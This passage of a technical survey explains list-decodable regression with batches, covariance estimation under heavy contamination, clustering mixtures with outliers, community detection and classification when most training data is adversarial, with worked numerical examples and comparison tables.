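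Their method improves a candidate u by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared prediction error fastest. On genuine data, the gradient is on average u − w, so the candidate stops moving only when it reaches w. Outliers can distort the gradient, so a multifilter searches for a set of batches that contains enough genuine ones and whose gradients have small variance. By the same reasoning as in the variance certificate, the remaining distortion is of order ‖u − w‖/√(αb). If αb is well above 1, this is smaller than the gradient, and the candidate keeps moving towards w. With smaller batches, the outliers may cancel the gradient while u is still far from w, so the approach can't work with batches much smaller than 1/α.

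### Smaller batches through higher moments

The 2025 paper avoids this limit by using higher moments of the batch averages. The algorithm first averages yx over each batch, then runs a sum-of-squares algorithm for list-decodable mean estimation on these averages. If w has length R, much larger than σ, and the algorithm uses t-th moments, the best candidate has error of order R · α^(−6/t)/√b, ignoring factors that depend on t. A batch size somewhat above α^(−12/t) brings the error below R/2.

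The mean algorithm requires moment bounds with sum-of-squares proofs for the batch averages, but the assumption provides them only for x. The Marcinkiewicz-Zygmund inequality, a classical result in probability theory, bounds the moments of a sum of independent terms using the moments of each term. The paper therefore gives a sum-of-squares proof of this inequality, which its authors believe is the first.

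As in Raghavendra and Yau's method for single samples, the algorithm then subtracts each candidate's predictions from the labels and repeats the process on the residuals until the best candidate's error is of order σ or less. Each round at least halves that error but multiplies the length of the list by about 1/α.

Batches let the algorithm shorten the list after every round. A candidate stays on the list only if the algorithm can assign it a weighted set of batches with total weight at least 0.9α of all batches. Compared with each distant candidate, it must have the smaller squared error on all but a fraction α/20 of that weight. Two distant candidates can't both have the smaller error on the same batch, so their sets overlap very little, and the usual counting argument leaves about 4/α candidates that are far apart. A candidate near w passes the test because the genuine batches can serve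 as its set.

The final guarantee is usually written with δ = 12/t. In the table, b is the batch size, and the entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and factors that depend only on δ.

| Method | Samples per batch | List length | Order of error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single samples, Karmalkar and colleagues | 1 | 1/α | σ/α + η | (d/αη)^O(1/α⁸η⁸) |
| Das, Jain, Kong and Sen | 1/α | 1/α² | σ/√(αb) | polynomial in d, b and 1/α |
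| *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* | α^(−δ) | 1/α | σα^(−δ/2)/√b | polynomial for fixed δ |

The newer result needs stronger assumptions, since the moments of x must have certified bounds up to a degree of order 1/δ. The table also omits large factors. The required batch size includes a factor of t²/4 and another that depends on the moment bounds. Even without the second factor, and ignoring constants, the required size is below 1/α only when α is below about 0.0002. For δ = 1/2, the number of batches in the proof grows as (48d)⁹⁶, which is about 10³⁵³ when d = 100. Nobody could collect that much data, but the theorem does show that the exponent of d doesn't have to grow as α falls, even with batches far smaller than 1/α.

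### How small a batch can be

Letting the degree t grow with log(1/α) allows the algorithm to handle batches as small as order log²(1/α), but makes the running time quasi-polynomial. Batches much smaller than log(1/α) probably don't help, for a reason related to the lower bound for single samples.

A learner with ungrouped data, in which a fraction α₁ of the points are genuine, can group the points at random into batches of three. Each batch is entirely genuine with probability α₁³, so the learner can run an algorithm for batches of three on these groups with α = α₁³. If the algorithm's exponent of d grew only as log(1/α), the learner would solve the single-sample problem with an exponent of order 3 log(1/α₁). The lower bound requires an exponent of at least order 1/√α₁, which is far larger when α₁ is small. An algorithm this fast for batches of three would therefore have to use more than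 statistical queries.

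## Estimating an unknown covariance

The algorithms for means rely on a known scale σ, and the regression algorithms assume that x has variance 1 in every direction. If the covariance matrix Σ of the inliers is unknown, the learner has no scale for measuring its errors. An error of 0.01 in a variance is negligible when the true variance is 1, but it is 100 times the true variance when that variance is 0.0001.

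Suppose the inliers follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with variance 1 horizontally and 0.0001 vertically. Nearly all of them lie within 0.03 of the horizontal axis. The table compares three candidates that all have the correct horizontal variance. The overlap is the probability mass that two distributions share, which is 1 minus their total variation distance.

| Candidate's vertical variance | Error in that variance | Overlap with the true Gaussian |
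|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.0001 | none |

The candidate with the smallest error is the worst of the three, because all of its draws lie exactly on the axis, where the true Gaussian has probability zero. The errors also depend on the units. Converting the vertical measurements from metres to centimetres raises the second candidate's error from 0.0099 to 99.

Outliers can also hide how flat the inliers are. Ivkov and Kothari point out in *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* that a learner can't tell whether the inliers come from N(0, 1) or N(0, α²). The density of N(0, α²), multiplied by α, is at most the density of N(0, 1) everywhere, so an α fraction of the samples from N(0, 1) could be inliers drawn from N(0, α²). At α = 0.1, a standard Gaussian cloud in the plane could contain inliers with standard deviation 0.1 in any one direction and 1 in the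 perpendicular direction.

In d dimensions, the flat direction could be any of the d axes. If a candidate's variances are all within a factor smaller than 1/α of the true ones, its variance must be below α along the flat axis and above α along the others. No candidate can satisfy this for two different choices of the flat axis, so a list with fewer than d candidates can miss the true covariance by a factor of 1/α or more, even with unlimited data.

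### Relative spectral and relative Frobenius error

To avoid the dependence on units, we can rescale the data so that a candidate H becomes the identity matrix. The true covariance then becomes H^(−1/2) Σ H^(−1/2). Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are ratios of true variance to candidate variance, and they all equal 1 if H is correct.

The relative spectral error is the smallest Δ for which

(1/Δ) · vᵀHv ≤ vᵀΣv ≤ Δ · vᵀHv for every direction v,

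where vᵀΣv is the true variance along v. It equals the largest of the ratios λᵢ and their inverses 1/λᵢ, so a perfect candidate has Δ = 1. The relative Frobenius error adds up the errors in all directions:

‖H^(−1/2) Σ H^(−1/2) − I‖_F = √((λ₁ − 1)² + … + (λ_d − 1)²).

For example, let d = 10,000, H = I and Σ = 1.1 · I. Every ratio is 1.1, so the relative spectral error is only 1.1, but the relative Frobenius error is √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. The overlap between the two Gaussians is below 0.1%. A point's squared distance from the origin averages 10,000 under one and 11,000 under the other, with a standard deviation of about 150, so this distance alone nearly always shows which Gaussian the point came from. A fixed relative spectral error therefore does not guarantee any minimum overlap when d can be arbitrarily large.

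A moderate Frobenius error is not enough either. If Σ has variance 0.000001 in one direction and 1 in all the others, then H = I has a relative Frobenius error just below 1 but a relative spectral error of a million, and the overlap is about 0.3%. A Frobenius error of F does limit the number of directions in which H greatly overestimates the variance. Each direction where the variance under Σ is less than half the variance under H adds at least 1/4 to F², so there are at most 4F² of them.

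The total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is proportional to the Frobenius error when that error is below a small constant. List-decodable learning rarely achieves errors that small. But if both errors are at most Δ and the means are also close, the Gaussians overlap by at least exp(−Δ^O(1)), which doesn't depend on d.

### The first polynomial-time algorithm

Ivkov and Kothari gave the first algorithm that controls both errors in polynomial time for fixed α. It works even against the stronger adversary that replaces genuine points instead of only adding fake ones, so the surviving inliers may be a biased subset. The genuine distribution must satisfy two conditions:

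- **Certifiable anti-concentration**, as in regression, except that "close to zero" is relative to the inliers' standard deviation in each direction.
- **Certifiable hypercontractivity**, the condition on quadratic functions from subspace recovery.

The algorithm pairs points at random and takes the difference within each pair to remove the unknown mean, as difference-of-pairs filtering does. It divides each difference by √2 so that differences between two genuine points still have covariance Σ.

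The proof compares overlapping groups of points. In any direction, the tenth of a Gaussian group's points closest to zero has an average square of about 0.005 times the group's variance, a lower bound that comes from anti-concentration. The tenth farthest from zero has an average square of about 4.4 times the variance. So if two Gaussian groups of equal size share a tenth of their points, their variances are within a factor of about 840 of each other in every direction.

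In a sum-of-squares version of this argument, the certificate includes an error term proportional to the largest variance in any direction. This term can exceed the variance in directions where the data varies little. If the largest variance is K times the smallest, making the error term small enough requires polynomials of degree on the order of K. Ivkov and Kothari instead start with a rough estimate that may be poor in low-variance directions, then improve it by repeating four steps.

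1. The algorithm removes points until the remaining data, outliers included, have thin tails relative to their own variance in every direction. It scores points with a pseudo-expectation and removes groups of high-scoring points that consist almost entirely of outliers.
2. It rescales the remaining data to have an average square of 1 in every direction.
3. It solves a sum-of-squares program with the same switches as for regression, but with the covariance as the unknown. Votes from sets of 41 points give on the order of 1/α²² candidates. One of them, Σ̂, satisfies Σ ≤ Σ̂ ≤ O(1/α¹³⁸) · Σ + O(α¹²) · I, where ≤ compares variances in every direction. The last term allows Σ̂ to be far too large in directions where the inliers have almost no variance.
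4. If a candidate has variance above 2α⁶ in every direction, that term hardly matters and the candidate is final. Otherwise the algorithm picks a direction in which the candidate is flatter than this and removes every point whose squared position along it exceeds 1/2. If the candidate is right, almost none of these points are inliers. The algorithm then returns to step 1 with the remaining points, treating each candidate separately.

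Step 1 ensures that step 4 removes enough points. Suppose that, along some direction, one of 1,000 points is 31.6 from zero and the rest are at zero, so their average square is 1. Step 4 would remove only that one point, and the algorithm might need hundreds of rounds, each of which lengthens the list. After step 1, the fourth moment in that direction is at most M, so the Paley–Zygmund inequality implies that at least a fraction 1/(4M) of the points have a squared position above 1/2. This mild form of anti-concentration follows from moment bounds alone, so the algorithm can enforce it even when most of the data are outliers.

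Each round removes at least a fraction of order α¹⁰ of the data, while the inliers lost in step 4 make up only a fraction of order α¹². The algorithm rejects a candidate once fewer than αn/2 points remain, so there are at most about log(1/α)/α¹⁰ rounds. But the list can grow by a factor of 1/α²² in every round. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the bound on its length has about 500 billion digits. The theorem states an exponent of order 1/α⁶ for the list length, but the proof gives 1/α¹⁰. Ivkov and Kothari expect that a better method could reduce the length to order 1/α.

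One of the final candidates has a relative spectral error of order 1/α¹⁵⁰. To control the Frobenius error, the algorithm rescales the data by each candidate and solves another sum-of-squares program, this time of fixed degree. After rescaling, the inliers' variances lie within a known range, so the proof needs only hypercontractivity. Votes from pairs of points give about 1/α⁴ refined candidates, one of which has a relative Frobenius error of order 1/α¹⁵². With the covariance roughly known, Kothari and Steinhardt's mean-estimation algorithm finds a mean accurate to within some power of 1/α standard deviations in every direction.

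These exponents make the bounds useless for any real dataset, but the errors don't depend on d or on how close Σ is to singular. If Σ has zero variance in some direction, any candidate with finite relative spectral error must also have exactly zero variance there. This is why the same algorithm recovers subspaces and noise-free regressors almost perfectly.

Computers can't always store such a candidate. If the flat direction in the plane is (√(3/5), √(2/5)), no matrix with rational entries is flat in exactly that direction, so every rational candidate has zero overlap with the true Gaussian. Ivkov and Kothari therefore assume that Σ has rational entries with a limited number of digits. The algorithm can then round very small variances to zero and recover the flat directions exactly.

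### A faster algorithm that can miss thin directions

The algorithm needs d^poly(1/α) samples, where poly(1/α) is some fixed power of 1/α. There is good evidence that an efficient method can't avoid this if it has to find directions in which the inliers have little variance. In a regression problem with little noise, the inliers have little variance in the direction (w, −1), so the statistical query lower bound for regression applies here too.

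Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Algorithm for List-Decodable Covariance Estimation in Relative Frobenius Norm*, avoid this obstacle by bounding only the Frobenius error. A single thin direction adds at most 1 to the square of that error, so the algorithm doesn't have to find it. They can therefore replace the sum-of-squares programs with a multifilter, which relies on eigenvector calculations.

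The algorithm takes the average of xxᵀ over the current dataset as its candidate H and rescales the data by H^(−1/2). It then treats each rescaled point's table of products xxᵀ as a vector with d² entries and finds the direction in which these vectors vary most. This direction is a matrix A with Frobenius norm 1, and it gives each point the value xᵀAx. The algorithm then does one of three things:

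- If the values have an average squared distance from their median of at most about log²(1/α)/α⁷, it stops and keeps the dataset, provided that at least αn/2 points remain.
- If the values are more spread out than this but most of them lie in a short interval, it removes one point at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the median. Outliers account for almost all of the total, so the removed point is very likely to be an outlier.
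- If the values cover a long range even after the algorithm ignores the αn/9 smallest and largest, it finds a stretch that contains few points and splits the dataset in the middle of it. Nearly all the inliers have values close together, so they end up on the same side.

The stopping rule applies the variance certificate for means to the tables. If the tables have variance at most V in every direction, the inliers' average table is within √(V/α) of the overall average. After rescaling, the overall average is I. If the inliers have mean zero, their average table is close to H^(−1/2) Σ H^(−1/2), so the distance between the two averages is essentially the relative Frobenius error. With V of order log²(1/α)/α⁷, the error is of order log(1/α)/α⁴.

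Like the polynomial multifilter, the algorithm also needs a bound on how much the values xᵀAx can vary among inliers, which depends on the unknown Σ. Diakonikolas and colleagues get this from a one-sided bound on Σ. If a dataset still contains most of the inliers, they make up roughly an α fraction of it, so the dataset's average square in any direction must be at least roughly α times the inliers' average square. The true variance is therefore at most 3/α times the candidate's in every direction. For Gaussian inliers with mean zero, the variance of xᵀAx is then at most 18/α², whatever A is.

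The splits don't overlap, unlike those of the multifilter for means, so the final datasets are disjoint. Each contains at least αn/2 points, so there are at most 2/α of them, or 20 when α = 0.1. One of them contains at least 99.9% of the inliers that the adversary left in the sample, which makes the method useful for clustering mixtures.

In the table, n is the number of points, and the entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

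| | Ivkov and Kothari | Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool | sum-of-squares programs | eigenvector calculations |
| Relative spectral error | 1/α¹⁵⁰ | no bound, but Σ ≤ (3/α) · H |
| Relative Frobenius error | 1/α¹⁵² | log(1/α)/α⁴ |
| Guaranteed overlap with the true Gaussian | exp(−(1/α)^O(1)) | none |
| List length | (1/α)^(1/α¹⁰) | 1/α |
| Samples | d^poly(1/α) | d²/α⁶ |
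| Running time | n^poly(1/α) | n²d² |

The newer algorithm is much faster, but its guarantee is still weak at moderate dimensions. At α = 0.1, the bound on the Frobenius error is about 23,000, ignoring constants. A candidate with far too much variance in every direction has an error of about √d, so the bound rules it out only when d exceeds roughly 500 million.

### Which conditions are necessary

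For the newer algorithm to work, every quadratic function of the inliers must have variance of the same order as for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and must take extreme values on very few inliers. The algorithm doesn't need anti-concentration, or sum-of-squares proofs that the inliers have these properties. Ivkov and Kothari's algorithm needs certificates of anti-concentration, which researchers have found for only a few families of distributions.

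Some anti-concentration is necessary for a spectral guarantee with a short list. In the earlier example of regression on random bits, each of the d groups that could be the inliers has zero variance in a different direction. A candidate with finite relative spectral error must have zero variance in exactly the same direction as the inliers, so it can be correct for only one of the groups.

The Frobenius guarantee requires some control of quadratic functions. Suppose the sample consists of 20 equally large Gaussian groups centred at the origin, each with variance 1.5 in a random half of the coordinates and 0.5 in the rest. With α = 1/2, any ten groups could together be the inliers, which gives 184,756 possibilities. In a million dimensions, the covariances of any two possibilities are at least about 70 apart in Frobenius norm, and this distance grows as √d. The adversary can make the number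 of possibilities arbitrarily large by using more groups, so no list whose length depends only on α can guarantee an error that doesn't grow with d. All of these possible inlier distributions have thin tails and are anti-concentrated, but some of their quadratic functions vary far more than a Gaussian's would.

Neither example shows that the exact conditions in the two theorems are necessary. It is also unclear whether an efficient algorithm with a spectral guarantee needs a certificate of anti-concentration or only the property itself.

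## From a list of candidates to the clusters of a mixture

The biologist in the first section had measurements from ten equally common species and cared about only one. If she wants to study all ten, she can use the same list. With α = 0.1, any of the ten species can be treated as the inliers and the other nine as outliers, so the list has to contain a candidate near the centre of every species. If the guarantee fails with probability at most 0.1% for each species, it holds for all ten at once with probability at least 99%.

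Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart assign each data point to the nearest candidate in such a list and then estimate each group from its own points. This works if the distance between any two centres is more than a small multiple of the list's error.

Suppose the ten groups are Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, their centres are at least 20 apart, and the list has a candidate within 3 of each centre. Whether a point from group 1 is nearer to the candidate for group 1 or group 2 depends only on its position along the line through the two candidates, so it doesn't matter that in 10,000 dimensions the point is about 100 away from both. The candidates are at least 14 apart, so the halfway mark is at least 7 from the first candidate and, measured along the line, at least 4 from the centre of group 1. The probability that a point is that far from its centre in a given direction is about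 0.00003. With nine other candidates, at most about 3 points in 10,000 are assigned to the wrong group.

The list may also contain candidates that are not near any centre. The learner can remove them with the pruning procedure from the section on short lists. Pruning increases the error, so the centres have to be farther apart than 20, but the required distance is still a multiple of the list's error.

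Once the points are sorted, the learner can average each group separately, which gives much more accurate estimates than the candidates on the list.

### How far apart the centres have to be

The separation between clusters has to exceed the list's error at α = 1/k, so a smaller error lets the learner tell closer clusters apart. Under bounded covariance, an error of order σ/√α requires a separation of order σ√k.

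In general, no method can work with much less separation. Suppose each of k groups has its own axis. Each pair of groups shares one location, with coordinate s on both of their axes and 0 on all the others, and each group is spread evenly over its k − 1 locations. With k = 100, each group has variance at most σ² = s²/99 in every direction, and the centres are 13.9σ apart. But every location belongs equally to two groups, so even a learner who knows the whole distribution assigns half of the points wrongly.

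Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) nearly reach this limit with FastMultifilter, their algorithm for list-decoding means. It sorts 99% of the points correctly, given on the order of dk samples from k equally large groups whose centres are σ√k apart, up to logarithmic factors. Older spectral methods needed a separation of order σk under bounded covariance and took about ndk operations. FastMultifilter runs in time of order n^(1+ε₀) · max(k, d) for any fixed ε₀ > 0, and it tolerates a fraction of outliers proportional to the size of the smallest group.

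Charikar and colleagues had already handled separations close to σ/√α, but their method may split one group into several clusters. They argue that this is unavoidable with an adversary, who can place a fake cluster so close to a real one that the learner must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one.

Spherical Gaussian groups, which have the same variance in every direction, can be closer together. In 2002, Vempala and Wang projected the data onto k dimensions that nearly contain all the centres and then compared distances between points. If the variance is 1, the squared distance between two projected points from the same group averages 2k, with a standard deviation of about 2.8√k. For two points from groups whose centres are Δ apart, the average rises by Δ². So Δ² has to be at least some multiple of √k, and Δ at least some multiple of k^(1/4). With k = 10,000 and Δ = 40, the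 average goes from 20,000 to 21,600, a rise of more than five standard deviations.

In 2018, three teams broke this barrier independently: Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart; Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li; and Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer. They used higher moments to reach a separation of k^γ for any fixed γ > 0, in time d^poly(1/γ). Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, trace all three results to the fact that any large enough subset of the data whose first t moments look Gaussian in every direction must essentially be one of the groups, where t is of order 1/γ. Reaching a separation of only a power of log k requires t to grow with k. The t-th moments form a table of dᵗ numbers, so even writing them down then takes more than polynomial time.

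Li and Liu get the same information without writing out the table.

1. They take two data points and divide the difference by √2. If both points come from the same group, the result follows N(0, I). Otherwise its mean is at least Δ/√2 from the origin.
2. They use the average of the degree-t Hermite tensor, as in the section on longer lists, to tell the two cases apart. With t of order log k/log log k, the gap between them is a large power of k.
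3. They compress the tensor one degree at a time. A summary of k numbers at one degree, combined with the d coordinates of the data, gives dk numbers at the next, and an eigenvector calculation reduces these to k again. To make this possible, they replace the Hermite tensor with a random one that has the same average and is a sum of polynomially many simple products.
4. For a pair from the same group, the final k numbers form a vector of length below k⁵⁰. For a pair from different groups, the length is at least k¹⁰⁰.

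The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any separation of order log^(1/2+c) k with c > 0, provided no group is extremely small. Any method needs a separation of at least order √log k, because there can be k − 1 wrong centres to which a point might be assigned, and the probability that it falls halfway to any given one must be well below 1/k.

As with mixtures of linear regressions, this doesn't contradict the lower bound for list decoding, because the algorithm uses the structure of all the groups. Every group must be a Gaussian, or a shifted copy of one Poincaré distribution that the learner can sample from.

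The table omits constants throughout and logarithmic factors in the second row. The Gaussian rows assume variance 1.

| Groups | Method | Order of separation | At k = 10,000 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | Older spectral methods | σk | 10,000σ | polynomial |
| Bounded covariance | Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) | σ√k | 100σ | n^(1+ε₀) · max(k, d) |
| Spherical Gaussian | Vempala and Wang | k^(1/4) | 10 | polynomial |
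| Spherical Gaussian | The three 2018 results | k^γ | 3.2 for γ = 1/8 | d^poly(1/γ) |
| Spherical Gaussian | Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, with more moments | log^(3/2) k | 28 | poly(d, k^(log k)) |
| Spherical Gaussian | Li and Liu | log^(1/2+c) k | 3.8 for c = 0.1 | polynomial |
| Spherical Gaussian | Limit for any method | √log k | 3.0 | |

These rates describe very large k. Ignoring constants, log^(3/2) k is smaller than k^(1/4) only when there are more than about 24 million groups.

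### Groups of different widths and sizes

The bounded-covariance results above measure every separation against the widest group. Suppose one group has standard deviation 1, and two very tight groups lie 0.5 apart and 100 away from the wide one. The three clusters are obvious, but the two tight ones are too close together for a method that needs every separation to be a multiple of √3 times the largest σ.

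Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation*, require only that the centres of groups i and j be at least a large constant times (σᵢ + σⱼ)/√α apart, where σᵢ is the width of group i and α is a lower bound on the size of every group. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the widths. It first uses list-decodable mean estimation to produce a long list of possible centres. For each possible centre and width, it then solves a convex program to check whether some subset of the points could be a cluster of that width around that centre. If the k groups are equally large, it returns exactly k sets, each differing from its true group by at most 4.5% of the group's size.

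When the groups differ in size, even unlimited data may not determine the correct clustering. Suppose the data form four tight piles of equal size, in two pairs. The piles in each pair are 1 apart, and the pairs are very far apart. If the learner knows only that there are three groups, each with at least a quarter of the data, then either pair could be a single group. The two possible clusterings differ on at least a quarter of the points.

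Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore return a refinement, which in this example is the four separate piles. In general, a refinement is a collection of disjoint sets, each with at least 0.92αn points, that somebody with outside knowledge could merge into the true groups with few errors. The merged sets miss at most 4.5% of each group. Like a list of means, a refinement leaves a choice that can't be made from the data alone, but the only choice is which sets to merge.

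### When outliers outnumber the smallest group

The guarantees for complete clusterings allow outliers only up to about the size of the smallest group. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* allows more. Let w be the smallest group's share of the sample and β the outliers' share. An adversary with enough outliers can make β/w fake copies of the smallest group. With seven groups, w = 0.02 and β = 0.12, the adversary can make six copies, so the list may need 13 entries to include all seven real groups.

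An ordinary list-decoding algorithm with α set to the smallest group's share of the data would cover every group. But it would give the largest group no better a guarantee than the smallest, and for each group it would treat all the other genuine groups as outliers.

The new algorithm avoids both problems. The learner needs only a lower bound w_low on the groups' shares. For Gaussian groups whose centres are at least of order √log(1/w_low) apart, the list has k + O(β/w_low) candidates, and the error for a group with share w is of order

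√log((w + β)/w).

This is the error the learner would get from a sample containing only that group and the outliers. Its order is the best possible unless the list is far longer. When the outliers make up a fraction r ≤ 0.001 of such a sample, the error falls to order r√log(1/r).

Suppose a large group makes up 99.94% of the data, a small one 0.01% and outliers 0.05%. Ignoring constants, ordinary list decoding returns about 10,000 candidates, with an error of about 3.0 for both groups. The new method returns about seven candidates, with an error of 1.3 for the small group and 0.0014 for the large one.

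The algorithm first divides the sample into smaller datasets and then estimates a mean in each.

1. It runs a list-decoding algorithm with α = w_low to get rough candidates. Around each candidate, it marks out a narrow region and one three times as wide. If the narrow region contains more than a negligible part of a group, the wide region contains nearly all of that group.
2. It looks for a candidate whose wide region holds at most twice as many points as its narrow region. It copies the points in the wide region to a new dataset and deletes those in the narrow region from the sample. It repeats this until no candidate qualifies, then saves any substantial remainder as one more dataset. Every group ends up almost complete in some dataset, along with at most O(βn) other points.
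3. Within each dataset, the group's share is unknown, so the algorithm runs list decoding with many guesses for α. Starting with the largest guess, it keeps a candidate only if enough points lie near it to match the guess and no candidate it has already kept is too close.

The paper also tests the method, using a multifilter for the list-decoding step. Its main experiment has 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. Seven Gaussian groups, with centres at least 40 apart, each make up between 2% and 30% of the data, and 1,200 points are outliers. In one attack, the outliers form three fake clusters of 400 points each around the smallest group, which has only 200 points. In another, they form a line leading away from that group, and in a third, they are distributed like one broad Gaussian covering the whole dataset.

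The experiment measures each algorithm's error on the worst-estimated group when the list has ten entries, enough for the seven real groups and three fake ones. Over 100 runs per setting, the new method clearly outperformed ordinary list decoding in both this error and the list length needed to reach a given error. But DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that looks for dense regions and has no guarantee for this problem, did about as well and ran much faster. The new method took about five minutes per attack on a 128-core cluster, and tuning its seven parameters required a search over about 250 configurations.

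In a second experiment, 56% of the 22,650 points were outliers. As w_low fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the new method's error on a group with a 20% share stayed roughly constant, while the error of ordinary list decoding rose. This is useful because a user will rarely know how small the smallest group is. But both experiments use synthetic data, and the authors don't draw firm conclusions about real datasets from them.

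### Groups with arbitrary covariances

Two groups can share a centre and still be easy to tell apart, for instance if one is a thin horizontal streak and the other a thin vertical one. Distances to the centres are then useless for sorting the points, so the learner needs a list of candidate covariances, such as the one from *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation*, as well as candidate means.

With ten equally large Gaussian groups and α = 0.1, that list contains a rough description of every group, even if the groups overlap. If the adversary replaces every point in nine of the groups, the list still contains a description of the tenth. Partial clustering here means that the learner recovers the surviving groups but can't necessarily assign every point to one of them. If two groups overlap heavily, no method could reliably sort their points.

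Ivkov and Kothari's algorithm recovers all the groups accurately if every pair of groups overlaps very little and the fraction of outliers is at most of order w/k, where w is the share of the smallest group. For ten equal groups this is about 1%, ignoring constants. The best earlier methods allowed only a fraction of k^(−O(k)), which for ten groups is one in ten billion if the constant in the exponent is 1. The new algorithm needs d^poly(k) samples, whereas Li and Liu's algorithm for spherical groups needs a number polynomial in both d and k. Statistical query lower bounds suggest that an exponent growing with k is unavoidable when the covariances are arbitrary, even without outliers.

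### Communities in a network

Charikar and colleagues also use list decoding to find communities in a network where most members may behave arbitrarily. For example, a service might have n accounts that can follow each other, some of which belong to communities. The smallest community contains a fraction α of all accounts. A community member follows each account in its own community with probability a/n and every other account with a smaller probability b/n. The remaining accounts can follow whomever they like, but they can't raise the probability that a community member follows them.

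Each account becomes a data point with n coordinates, one per account, with a 1 for each account it follows and a 0 for each it doesn't. The points from one community all have the same mean, which is a/n in the coordinates of fellow members and b/n elsewhere. Given a candidate close to this mean, we can therefore identify the community by picking the accounts whose coordinates in the candidate are nearer to a/n than to b/n.

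The algorithm returns O(1/α) sets of accounts. For every community, one of these sets differs from it by at most

O(a log(2/α)/(α²(a − b)²)) · n

accounts. This is useful only when it is well below αn, the size of the smallest community. If b = a/2, then a, and with it the average number of accounts a member follows, has to be of order log(2/α)/α³.

The first of the three factors of 1/α comes from the squared error of list-decodable mean estimation. The second arises because a community supplies only αn points in n dimensions, so the sample variance in some directions is about 1/α times the true variance. The third comes from comparing the number of misclassified accounts with αn.

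The best efficient methods known at the time for networks without an adversary needed an average degree of order 1/α². At α = 0.1, ignoring constants, a member has to follow about 100 accounts with those methods and about 3,000 with the robust method.

Because the gap is so small, Charikar and colleagues suggested that efficient algorithms might face the same limits with an adversary as without one. Later results for spherical Gaussians suggest otherwise, since Li and Liu's algorithm clusters mixtures in polynomial time at separations where the statistical query lower bound makes polynomial-time list decoding unlikely.

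## Classification: when one answer still carries a guarantee

When most of the data is corrupted, a learner estimating means, regressors or covariances must return a list. In binary classification, where each example has one of two labels, a single answer can still be useful. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, by Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), gives an efficient algorithm that returns one classifier even if an adversary added most of the training set. As far as they know, nobody had studied classification with this much corruption before.

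Each example has an input x, a vector of d measurements, and a label y, which is +1 or −1. As in the standard model, the adversary only adds examples. It chooses both their inputs and their labels. The contamination ratio Q is the total number of examples divided by the number of genuine, or clean, ones, so Q = 1/α.

The learner fixes a class of classifiers in advance, such as all halfspaces, which assign +1 to everything on one side of a flat boundary and −1 to everything on the other. Let opt be the smallest fraction of the whole sample, outliers included, that any classifier in the class gets wrong. With high probability, the algorithm's classifier satisfies

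error on new clean data ≤ Q · opt + ε.

Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 examples are clean, so Q = 5. If the best classifier is wrong on 100 of the 5,000, opt is 2% and the bound is 10%, plus ε. If it is wrong on 1,000, opt is 20% and the bound is 100%, which any classifier satisfies. Tossing a coin already achieves 50% error, so the guarantee is useful here only if some classifier makes fewer than 500 mistakes.

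### Why one classifier can be enough

Q · opt is the number of mistakes the best classifier makes divided by the number of clean examples. Suppose 1,000 examples are clean. A classifier that makes 100 mistakes on the whole sample makes at most 100 on the clean part. Two such classifiers can disagree on at most 200 examples, so they agree on at least 80% of the clean ones. The adversary can make two very different classifiers look plausible only by adding examples that each of them gets wrong or by exploiting a class flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

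The adversary can always make the guarantee empty by copying all 1,000 clean inputs with their labels flipped. Every classifier then gets one example in each pair wrong, for 1,000 mistakes. If the adversary labels its other 3,000 examples with some classifier from the class, that classifier makes no further mistakes, so opt is 20% and the bound is 100%. This is the classification version of the two identical clusters that made it impossible to estimate the mean with a single answer. The empty guarantee doesn't contradict that result.

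A learner that knows Q can at least find out which case it is in by counting its classifier's mistakes on the sample, but a learner with a list of means has no such check.

The guarantee is most useful when the outliers have unusual inputs but mostly sensible labels. It is too loose for crude noise. If 4,000 outliers have random labels, perhaps from careless crowd workers, the best halfspace is wrong on about 2,000 examples and the bound is 200%. But if the outliers' inputs resemble the clean ones, the random labels add about the same number of mistakes to every halfspace, so minimising mistakes would still lead to roughly the right one.

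Minimising mistakes is also enough to prove the guarantee if computing time is unlimited. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, point out that this works for any class with finite VC dimension, meaning it can't fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. But there is strong evidence that learning even halfspaces from noisy labels is computationally hard when the inputs can have any distribution. Efficient algorithms therefore make assumptions about the distribution, such as that it is Gaussian, and these fail when most of the inputs are adversarial.

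### How much the factor Q could improve

Klivans and colleagues prove that if a class contains a classifier and its exact opposite, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the class contains every classifier on them, no learner can guarantee an error below Q · opt.

The second proof uses the flipped copies, which make the sample independent of the true labels. The true classifier may therefore be the exact opposite of the learner's most likely answer. If it is, the learner is wrong on every input whenever it gives that answer. With two possible inputs there are only four classifiers, so this happens with probability at least 1/4, too often for a guarantee that should hold with probability 99%.

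In this proof the bound is already 100%, but a smaller version of the trick shows that the factor Q also matters when the bound is useful. Suppose two halfspaces f and g disagree on 10% of clean inputs, and one of them produced the labels. The adversary copies the roughly 100 clean examples on which they disagree, flips the labels of the copies, and adds 3,900 correctly labelled examples on which f and g agree. The sample looks the same whether f or g produced the labels. The best classifier makes 100 mistakes, so the bound is 10%. Any single classifier differs from f or from g on at least 5% of clean inputs, so no learner can guarantee an error below 5%.

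Klivans and colleagues leave open whether a learner could close this factor-of-two gap for particular classes, perhaps by randomising its predictions.

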